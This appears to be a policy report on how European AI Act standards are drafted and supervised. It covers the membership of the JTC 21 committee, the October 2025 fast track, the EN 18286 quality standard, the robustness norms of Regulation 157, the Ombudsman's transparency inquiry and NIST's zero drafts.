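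All of these radiologists were free to disregard the suggestion, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed to allow this. But the study included many more wrong suggestions than a good product would make. Radiologists who used the same software for months might learn when to distrust it, or they might stop checking it if it were nearly always right.

Other experiments have found less deference. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, two with 605 and 904 participants and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence about a case, and they did not follow it more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This comparison does not show whether they followed both too readily.

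Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) covers 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green would require a public agency to provide evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm. The rule would be demanding, but a hospital could follow it by doing roughly what Dratsch and colleagues did, inserting some wrong suggestions and counting how many its staff catch.

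### Norms too vague to test

Olleja and colleagues could find the half-second delay because the UN annex contains exact numbers and open-source versions of both models were available. The words "competent and careful" alone would not have let them find it, and many norms for AI are still worded that generally.

One example is robustness, roughly the ability of a system to keep working when conditions change. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no measure or threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) found that the available standards do not fill this gap. The only international text on robustness that Europe had adopted was a technical report about neural networks. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, a definition no system could meet if taken literally.

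Tamponi and colleagues argue that a testable requirement has to specify which part of the system's performance must stay stable, and against which disturbances. The answers can differ even between similar products, such as the two neural networks they compare, which read medical images for kidney cancer and tuberculosis. Researchers tested the kidney cancer network with six kinds of deliberate manipulation at three strengths each. They tested the tuberculosis network by training it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and then trying it on American ones.

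Suppose a tuberculosis program finds 95 of 100 cases at the hospital that supplied its training data, 94 when that hospital's images are slightly blurred, and 80 with images from another country. A provider could publish the comparison with blurred images and call the program robust, a critic could publish the comparison with the other country and call it fragile, and nothing in Article 15 would settle the disagreement.

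The difficulty comes partly from how the standards are designed. The Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general requirements for all sectors but also expects them to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, according to Tamponi and colleagues, who consider this barely feasible. The Commission's standardisation request allows more detail on specific sectors and calls for at least a range of technical options, but the planned standards remain mostly general.

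Under one proposal, general standards would cover principles and vocabulary, and more specific standards beneath them would list the likely disturbances in each field. The European standards bodies would also keep a collection of recommended tests, which they could update faster than a standard. Companies could suggest tests from their own experience, which would help keep the collection current, but a company has an obvious reason to suggest tests that its product passes. The suggestions would only be informative until the standards bodies made them official, so keeping out self-serving tests would depend largely on how carefully those bodies checked them.

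### Whether vague norms get tighter

Defenders of expert drafting can reply that a vague norm is a reasonable start because its drafters can tighten it as evidence arrives. The committee on surgical robots used this reasoning when it left autonomy out of its binding standard. Setting exact numbers too early can be worse than leaving them out, since an arbitrary figure in a regulation may look like a scientific finding.

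This partly worked for Regulation 157. Researchers at the Commission criticised the driver models in the original text for assuming that a driver either does nothing or brakes fully. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, they proposed a simulated driver that anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. In autumn 2021, a UN working party discussed a new model, which became the second model in the amended regulation. The amendments took effect on 4 January 2023 and also raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

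The amended annex also fixes some of the values that IEEE leaves to developers. The second model reacts in 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 6 m/s² and assumes that the other car brakes at no more than 7 m/s². Part of its method resembles Mobileye's formula without the acceleration terms. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the front car starts to slow down, the model begins to brake gently once the gap is below about 40 metres.

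But the UN added the new model without removing the old one, so manufacturers gained another option and the test did not clearly become stricter. The new model's developers had compared it with everyday driving, where near-crashes are rare. Two years after the amendments took effect, a study by Olleja and colleagues revealed that the model brakes too early in near-crashes.

Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) later reported that the second model could sort cut-ins by difficulty in a series of tests. But some of them had helped develop the model, and sorting cut-ins by difficulty is a different task from braking when a careful person would. The EU research project BERTHA has developed new models that represent a wider range of human drivers, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026). Olleja and colleagues recommend testing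 any future model on crashes as well as near-crashes, and adding a measure of how urgent the situation is.

Experience on the road could also expose weak norms, if manufacturers report it. In April 2026 the carmakers' association OICA proposed changes to Regulation 157's rules on monitoring and reporting incidents (*Proposal for a Supplement to the original text*, 2026). Manufacturers would report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, and authorities would have 14 days to enter information about remedies in a shared database.

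## Who writes the European standards for the AI Act

JTC 21 has to decide what words such as "appropriate" mean in the AI Act. Most of its members work for companies and consultancies according to one count, but not according to another.

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members for its January 2025 investigation. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 worked for universities and think tanks, and 13 for civil society organisations. The remaining 29 presumably worked for public authorities, standards bodies and the like.

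The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

### How both counts can be right

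Industry's share depends heavily on how consultants are classified. If seven of the 24 consultants in the campaigners' count called themselves independent, and they and the 29 others were counted as non-industry, the industry total would fall from 78 to 71 out of 143, just under half. But a freelance consultant might honestly tick "independent" while being paid by a large company.

The two counts also reached different people. Corporate Europe Observatory searched mainly on LinkedIn, where consultants have more reason than civil servants to mention the committee. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis (Gornet, 2025), reports that members use their role to win clients and advertise it on social media. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee on LinkedIn. The questionnaire may be biased the other way, because a trade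 union representative chairs the task group behind it, and members who care about inclusion were probably more likely to answer. The Commission gives no response rate.

Gornet made a third count, using the full list of people registered with working group 4, which deals with societal questions and human oversight.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Committee questionnaire | Gornet |
|---|---|---|---|
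| People counted | 143 members found online | Members who answered | All 218 people registered with one working group |
| Who classified them | The campaign group | Apparently the members themselves | The researcher, from public information |
| Result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia or independent | About three-quarters private, including consumer groups and think tanks |

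This sample is the best of the three, though it covers only one group. Its headline figure is easy to misread because "private" here means everyone outside government and universities. Large multinational companies made up almost a third of the members.

The Commission has no official figures because the membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. CEN and CENELEC sort members into categories, but Gornet found many entries blank and a single category for every kind of industry. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness, which may lead to better figures.

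### Who does the work

Most members write very little. Gornet and a colleague interviewed 16 of them between April and October 2024, and one interviewee estimated that about fifteen people were active across all the working groups. Many of the others read the documents and report back to their employers.

Being one of the few active members takes time that somebody has to pay for. One interviewee spent up to 11 hours a week in meetings of JTC 21 and its ISO/IEC counterpart. Some followed two online meetings at once on two computers. Academics said the work brought them little money and no publications, since standards don't name their authors.

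Interviewees from outside the large companies said an expert can delay a text by arguing over one paragraph for three hours until the others lose patience, or by insisting that the field is too immature for measurements. One interviewee told much the same story about seven colleagues with one line manager as Corporate Europe Observatory's source, and the two may be the same person. But two other interviewees reported seeing this kind of behaviour.

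People from the largest technology companies defended their role as a source of expertise, but one of them said, "When you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying".

Sixteen interviews can't show how often these tactics succeed, and some of the evidence points the other way. The head of a small company said big firms treated it with more respect once they saw it was leading the work on a text. Members also don't always divide by type of employer. Some civil society experts agreed with industry that standards should require companies to document their decisions rather than set thresholds, because they didn't want a committee to decide how much harm to people's rights is acceptable. Some academic computer scientists wanted as much technical detail as possible, to close loopholes.

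### Who runs the meetings and casts the votes

Organisations that represent weaker groups hold some of the leading posts. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body for small firms, convenes working group 2, which writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness task group. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

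Counting leadership posts doesn't show who writes the standards any more clearly than counting seats does. A convenor runs the discussion, and an editor collects the comments and directs the drafting. For the quality management standard, the convenor came from Small Business Standards and the editor, at least in early 2025, from Microsoft.

These bodies also have little money for the work they have to do. The Commission gives Small Business Standards about €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million and ETUC €366,000, and those sums cover their work on standards of every kind, from toys to machinery.

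None of the three can vote on the finished standard, and each national standards body consults its own committee before voting. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC event, ETUC (2026) pointed out that it does not have an expert for each of the 34 national members. It called its right to issue a formal opinion "nice to have", with "limited teeth".

Industry is well represented on the national committees that Corporate Europe Observatory could check. Companies held more than half of the seats on the French committee and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. The British committee had 89 members, two of them from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Delegation leaders must present the position their national committee has agreed on, which limits their control, but they can decide how hard to argue for it.

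### Whether names matter

Influence can also come from reputation. Simcoe and Waguespack measured this in *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011) at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. For a time, when unusually many drafts arrived at once, the emails announcing them replaced some authors' names with "et al." Whether readers saw a well-known name therefore depended on how many drafts had arrived and had little to do with how good the draft was.

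The researchers compared what happened when the emails hid well-known and lesser-known names. They found that names could explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between well-known authors and the rest. For example, if the IETF published 20% of well-known authors' drafts and 8% of everyone else's, the name would account for up to nine points of the 12-point gap. Drafts by well-known authors also received more attention on the discussion lists.

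The effect disappeared for drafts that had already passed a screening and received closer scrutiny. Unlike JTC 21, the IETF has no national votes, so the effect may not be the same size in JTC 21. But the study gives a reason to worry when a committee has less time to read.

### The fast track of October 2025

By autumn 2025 JTC 21 was badly late. The Commission's original deadline for the standards had been 30 April 2025, and the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the committees, put on hold any new AI project the Commission had not requested.

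Two weeks later they went further. At a meeting on 14–16 October, as CEN and CENELEC explained in a public statement, the boards adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026:

1. A small drafting group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments".
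3. If the national members approved a draft at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.
4. In that case, comments from the enquiry would wait for the next edition, which JTC 21 would start preparing straight after publication.

The statement did not name the six drafts.

MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that leaders of several of the standards, who were in charge of drafting, asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the usual way of building consensus. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) adds that several key people had opposed the change by 23 October.

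CEN and CENELEC defended the package as a temporary answer to an urgent demand. They said they had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. According to the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the committee's chair then worked with the convenors and project leaders on a plan that took the experts' concerns into account. The Commission supported the boards. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that month, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, as the newsletter's December edition reports.

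The drafting group may have changed less than its critics feared. If only about fifteen people were writing the standards anyway, a small group of active experts would be mostly the same people. But choosing experts because they are already active formalises the advantage of those whose employers pay for their time.

Skipping the formal vote matters more. Suppose a national member likes the draft on human oversight but thinks it should require tests with real operators. Ordinarily, the member can vote yes with a comment at the enquiry, then read the revised text and vote no at the formal vote if the committee has ignored the comment. On the fast track, the member can insist only by voting no at the enquiry, which could delay a standard it mostly supports. If the standard were published without the change and the Commission cited it, companies could rely on it until a second edition replaced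 it.

As an added safeguard, the Commission promised to assess every requested draft before the enquiry. The assessment could catch a clause that falls short of the Act's requirements, but it is less likely to help a consumer group whose proposal goes beyond them.

### EN 18286, the first to be finished

The standard on quality management took the longer route. It covers Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have documented procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports. It passed through these steps:

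1. The project won approval in October 2024, according to the Substack writer adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.
2. Working group 2 agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began.
3. The public enquiry closed on 22 January 2026.
4. A vote on "Formal Approval" closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the members apparently held the formal vote that the October measures would have let them skip.
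5. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, by the date that Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives.
6. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

EN 18286 now carries the presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it the first standard in support of the Act. The document's claim that "This standard changes everything" is an exaggeration, because most of the technical requirements for the AI system itself belong in the other standards.

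Corporate control does not fully explain how this text developed. Large American companies had wanted the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 to be used instead. The European draft that went to enquiry has an annex comparing it with that standard, and it takes many general definitions, often with changes, from ISO's model text for management systems. But it defines quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set many of its own requirements. According to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC contributed from the beginning.

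The draft was weaker on consulting the people an AI system affects. It put its guidance on consulting them about their fundamental rights in an "informative" annex, and such annexes contain no requirements.

CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 to a separate enquiry from November 2025 to February 2026 to consider adopting it as an ordinary European standard. Companies could then use it under a European label, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

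### The standards still to come

The other drafts were much further behind at the end of 2025. The table follows ETUC's December newsletter.

| Draft | State in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Experts were finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider the text |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry expected on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Enquiry expected on 11 February 2026 |
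| Conformity assessment | New start for the editorial team; enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Full redraft after a Commission review |
| Quality and governance of datasets | No working draft yet; the group needed more contributions |
| Bias | No working draft yet |

ISO and IEC were leading a separate standard on how AI systems should log events, which was already at the enquiry stage, with a closing date of 10 February 2026.

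It is harder to establish how far each draft had got by December 2026, because CEN and CENELEC treat unfinished projects as confidential. But Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, and describes it as the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. None of the seven drafts in the table can therefore have carried the presumption before then. That was only weeks before the end of the quarter in which CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have them ready.

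The drafts on datasets and bias had made the least progress, and they are also the two where political choices are hardest to avoid. The experts may have been stuck on those choices, but technical difficulty or a lack of volunteers could explain the delay just as well.

### How late standards moved the law

The delay helped to change the AI Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to apply the rules for high-risk systems only once companies had the standards and other support they needed. This would have spared companies from complying without guidance. It would also have let anyone able to slow down the committee postpone those rules, at least until the proposal's final cut-off dates.

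The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set calendar dates for when the duties for high-risk systems begin. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, got 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Without the change, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on 2 August 2026, about ten weeks before the first standard took legal effect.

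Some people in the committee suspected large companies of stalling. Corporate Europe Observatory heard this about the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, and one of Gornet's interviewees said that some companies would rather have no standards at all. But the interviewees also blamed the procedures. One recalled that it took two years to write the two paragraphs needed to launch the standard on trustworthiness. The Commission was slow too. JTC 21 began work in 2021 but didn't see the first draft of the Commission's request until the end of 2022.

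The postponement also weakens the case for the fast track, which CEN and CENELEC had justified by citing urgency. With 16 more months, the committee could give members a formal vote on most of the remaining drafts, as it apparently did with EN 18286. But companies need some of that time to apply the standards. If the standard on human oversight appeared in the Official Journal in June 2027, a firm that sells hiring software would have about six months to redesign its product, test it and train its customers.

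## Whether outsiders can see, challenge and correct the text

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about the closed way in which JTC 21 writes the standards for the AI Act. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more open.

Her inquiry provides fairly good evidence that the Commission can correct a standard, and the Commission has done so. Campaigners, small firms and the public have much less power to do this, and they still can't find out who wrote what.

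### The complaint and the inquiry

The campaigners first approached the Commission, sending written questions in December 2024 and meeting officials in January 2025. In May they formally requested the affiliations of JTC 21's members and the agendas and minutes of working group 2, which writes the standards on risk and quality management. On 28 August, after the campaigners had gone to the Ombudsman, the Commission replied that the department responsible did not hold such documents. The campaigners did not ask it to reconsider.

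According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), CEN and CENELEC put the minutes on their online platform after each meeting. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials in the unit supervising the AI Act can open JTC 21's folders there. Those officials can probably read the minutes, but EU access law covers only documents that an institution holds. The Commission evidently thinks that reading a file on somebody else's platform doesn't count as holding it.

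Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, put 13 questions to the Commission on three subjects:

- Review: how the Commission monitors the drafting, whether it has the expertise to judge the results, and what it will do about a deficient standard.
- Transparency: which confidentiality rules apply, and whether the public interest requires disclosure of the members and their work.
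- Inclusiveness: how many members represent industry, and whether the rules for the Commission's own expert groups could apply to standards committees.

She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of the members' employers and the results of any interim reviews of the drafts.

Anjinho's most pointed criticism concerned the Commission's statement in January 2025 that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce. She found this hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* judgment, under which the Commission must monitor the work in detail. The Commission replied in February 2026 that the campaigners had quoted it incompletely, leaving out its mention of its power to reject a standard. But the complaint did at least get the Commission to describe its responsibility more fully, as it now accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting.

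In April 2026 the Ombudsman wrote that the reply had clarified the monitoring but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission can legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision, which largely supported the Commission. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more, and that standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so.

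The Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. She judged how the Commission supervises them, so her finding doesn't show that JTC 21 has a balanced membership or that its drafting is fair.

Her suggestions are not binding either. EU institutions follow 78% of the Ombudsman's suggestions, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). That high rate may not mean much here, because the Commission could do everything Anjinho suggested and CEN and CENELEC could still refuse to publish any names.

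### What the Commission's review has changed

Seven Commission officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text.

In their February 2025 review of the drafts, officials objected to how the standards fitted together and to their structure and scope, as well as to the level of technical detail. They worked from a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should:

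- agree with EU law, without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably;
- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- contain reproducible tests that can show objectively whether a product complies;
- set requirements for the product, not for a company's competence or resources.

The first two criteria can conflict. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An official could object to a standard for hiring software that repeats the word, because it leaves the level undecided, or to one that requires 95% accuracy, because choosing that figure means interpreting the law.

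The last criterion does not fit EN 18286 well, because this quality management standard mostly covers how a company organises its work. The Commission cited the standard anyway, so its officials presumably use some judgement in applying the list.

The Commission's review had its clearest effect on ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission ruled unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty. One reason was that, as the Commission had told the campaigners, "risk" in the standard means risk to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

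Suppose a company discovers that its hiring program wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year, and that a repair would cost €100,000. Its lawyers estimate a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing €1 million, an expected loss of €20,000. If the company considers only its own risk, it saves money by not repairing the program. The small chance of a lawsuit doesn't matter if the risk being assessed is the harm to applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess their systems' impact on individuals, so a careful user of the standard might well repair the program. But the Commission needed a standard that starts with the risk to applicants.

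The Commission's ruling helped keep ISO/IEC 42001 out and make EN 18286 the route to the presumption of conformity instead. JTC 21's own experts had also resisted ISO/IEC 42001.

The ruling was also relatively easy, because the Act defines risk and officials could compare the two definitions. The Act doesn't define how much bias a hiring program may show, and the Commission leaves such technical content to the standards bodies. This kind of review is much better at catching a standard that contradicts the law than one that fills a gap in the law badly.

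Having the same unit advise the committee and help assess its work also creates some tension. Officials can spot problems early, whereas the Commission says that when it relied on outside consultants, standards commonly reached it with faults that led to rejection or further revision. But officials who have spent years helping to develop a text, and who are under pressure to get it finished, may be reluctant to reject it at the end.

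### Comments, objections and funding

A member of the public can't start a Commission review, but anyone can comment through a national standards body during the public enquiry, which comes late in the process. The enquiry for EN 18286 began about a year after the project's approval, and after working group 2 had unanimously agreed on the draft. A consumer group that wanted a different approach had to persuade experts who had just settled their own disagreements.

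It is hard to tell how often outsiders' comments succeed. CEN and CENELEC generally keep working documents within the organisations that take part, so an outsider can't follow what the experts did with each comment. An outsider could compare the enquiry draft with the published standard, but couldn't tell whose comment had led to a change. Under the October 2025 fast track, commenters may have to wait until the next edition for a change.

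Member states and the European Parliament have a stronger right under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, which lets them formally object that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

Objecting to a standard has worked for machinery. Germany objected to a standard for earth-moving machines because of its rules on how much the driver could see. In 2015 the Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from that clause and left the rest of the standard in force. An objection to an AI standard could also target a single weak clause, such as one on human oversight.

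The right to object has had little time to matter for AI, because the Commission cited the first AI standard only in October 2026. Most of the people a standard affects also cannot use the right themselves. A trade union that thinks EN 18286 is too weak has to find a government or a majority in Parliament to object on its behalf, and the Commission would then have to reconsider a standard it had recently approved.

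EU money helps some outsiders take part earlier. Besides Small Business Standards, ANEC and ETUC, the Commission funds the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS), which gets €833,000 a year. Together the four receive about €4.2 million, but this covers standards of every kind and doesn't guarantee attention to AI. The Commission says ECOS follows the work but doesn't take an active part in the technical discussions. Other grants pay for individual experts. Groups with expertise in children's rights, equality law and algorithm auditing also participate.

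Small Business Standards and ETUC proposed the committee's inclusiveness task group, which started in January 2023. The group's newsletter is one of the few regular public sources on JTC 21's work and had about 500 subscribers at the time of the Commission's reply. The full results of the group's membership survey and its proposals for making the committee more inclusive are on the closed platform.

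ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered that survey, or 75%, which is high for a voluntary questionnaire. Even this response rate doesn't settle the dispute over industry's share. Suppose 75 of the 146, a bare majority, came from outside industry. The non-industry share of the whole committee would then be 38% if all 49 people who didn't answer worked in industry, and 64% if none of them did.

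The funding has clearly given weaker groups a presence, but it is harder to establish what they have done with it. ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, yet without the minutes nobody outside the committee can check which clauses it changed or which of its proposals failed.

### What stays closed

| Information | Who can see it | Reason for restricting it |
|---|---|---|
| Members' names and the national bodies that appointed them | Committee members and some Commission officials | Protection of personal data |
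| Members' employers | Absent from the platform's member list | Participants may not pass on one another's identity or affiliation without consent |
| Agendas and minutes | Committee members, through the platform | Personal data and copyright |
| Working drafts | Organisations that take part in the work | Copyright and sales |
| Draft at public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body | Open for comment |

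There is a reasonable case for restricting some access to drafts, because standards bodies could lose customers if a draft nearly identical to the finished text were free. The Commission argues that EU law obliges it to refuse access to preparatory material when releasing it would harm those commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

Confidentiality can also improve discussion. An engineer may admit that a competitor's test is better, or disagree with their employer's official position, if nobody will repeat the remark outside the room. Publishing an unfinished draft can also mislead people, because a small company might redesign its product to follow a clause that is gone six months later.

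But these arguments don't justify keeping everything closed. Disclosing who employs the editor won't reduce sales of standards. Minutes could record which organisation proposed a change and what the committee decided, without quoting anyone. The UN's vehicle forum already lets outsiders see who sponsored each proposal, and the Commission publishes the membership of its own expert groups. If individual names are too sensitive, CEN and CENELEC could at least publish how many members work for each type of organisation.

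The rules also mainly keep information from patients' groups, journalists and start-ups, since the most influential firms have employees on the committee. The Commission points out that interested people can ask to join through their national standards body and then see the documents. But joining takes time and often money, and members have to accept the code of conduct. A campaigner who joined could learn that seven members share a line manager but would need consent to name them.

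Secrecy makes capture hard to prove. Without the minutes, an honest company also can't easily show that it won an argument because its tests were better.

The Ombudsman could only suggest changes, but legislators could now make them, because the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The proposals would make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*). Neither change would itself make the minutes public, but Parliament and the member states could add a duty to publish them, or to publish a list of members' employers.

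### Opening the first draft

All these checks come after a small group has started writing. The "zero drafts" of NIST, the US standards institute, involve outsiders sooner:

1. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline and invites comments from anyone.
2. Its staff write a draft that takes the comments into account. The contributors don't have to reach a consensus.
3. NIST submits the draft to a standards body as a proposal.
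4. The standards body follows its usual procedure and can change any part of the text.

In 2025, the pilot's first year, NIST published outlines for two drafts, one on documenting datasets and models and the other on testing AI systems. Neither had become a standard by the end of the year. The outlines show that a public institute can open the earliest stage of the work to outsiders, but not whether their suggestions survive in a finished standard.

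A zero draft is useful even if the standards body adopts little of its text, because anyone can compare it with the final standard. If a zero draft for surgical robots required the tool to stop within 50 milliseconds and the published standard allowed 200, a patients' group could see the change and demand a reason. Most white papers become public only after the interested companies have agreed on the text.

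Large firms would keep their advantage under NIST's method because they can pay people to answer every call for comments. NIST's staff also still decide which comments to use, and once NIST hands over the draft, the rest of the work may be as closed as before. Other countries might object to a US agency supplying the first text for an international standard, since that could give American firms an early start.

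The Commission could try something similar by publishing an outline with its request for a standard. It would have to be more involved in the technical content than it currently thinks it is allowed to be. The standards on datasets and bias would have been good candidates, since JTC 21 still had no working draft of either at the end of 2025.
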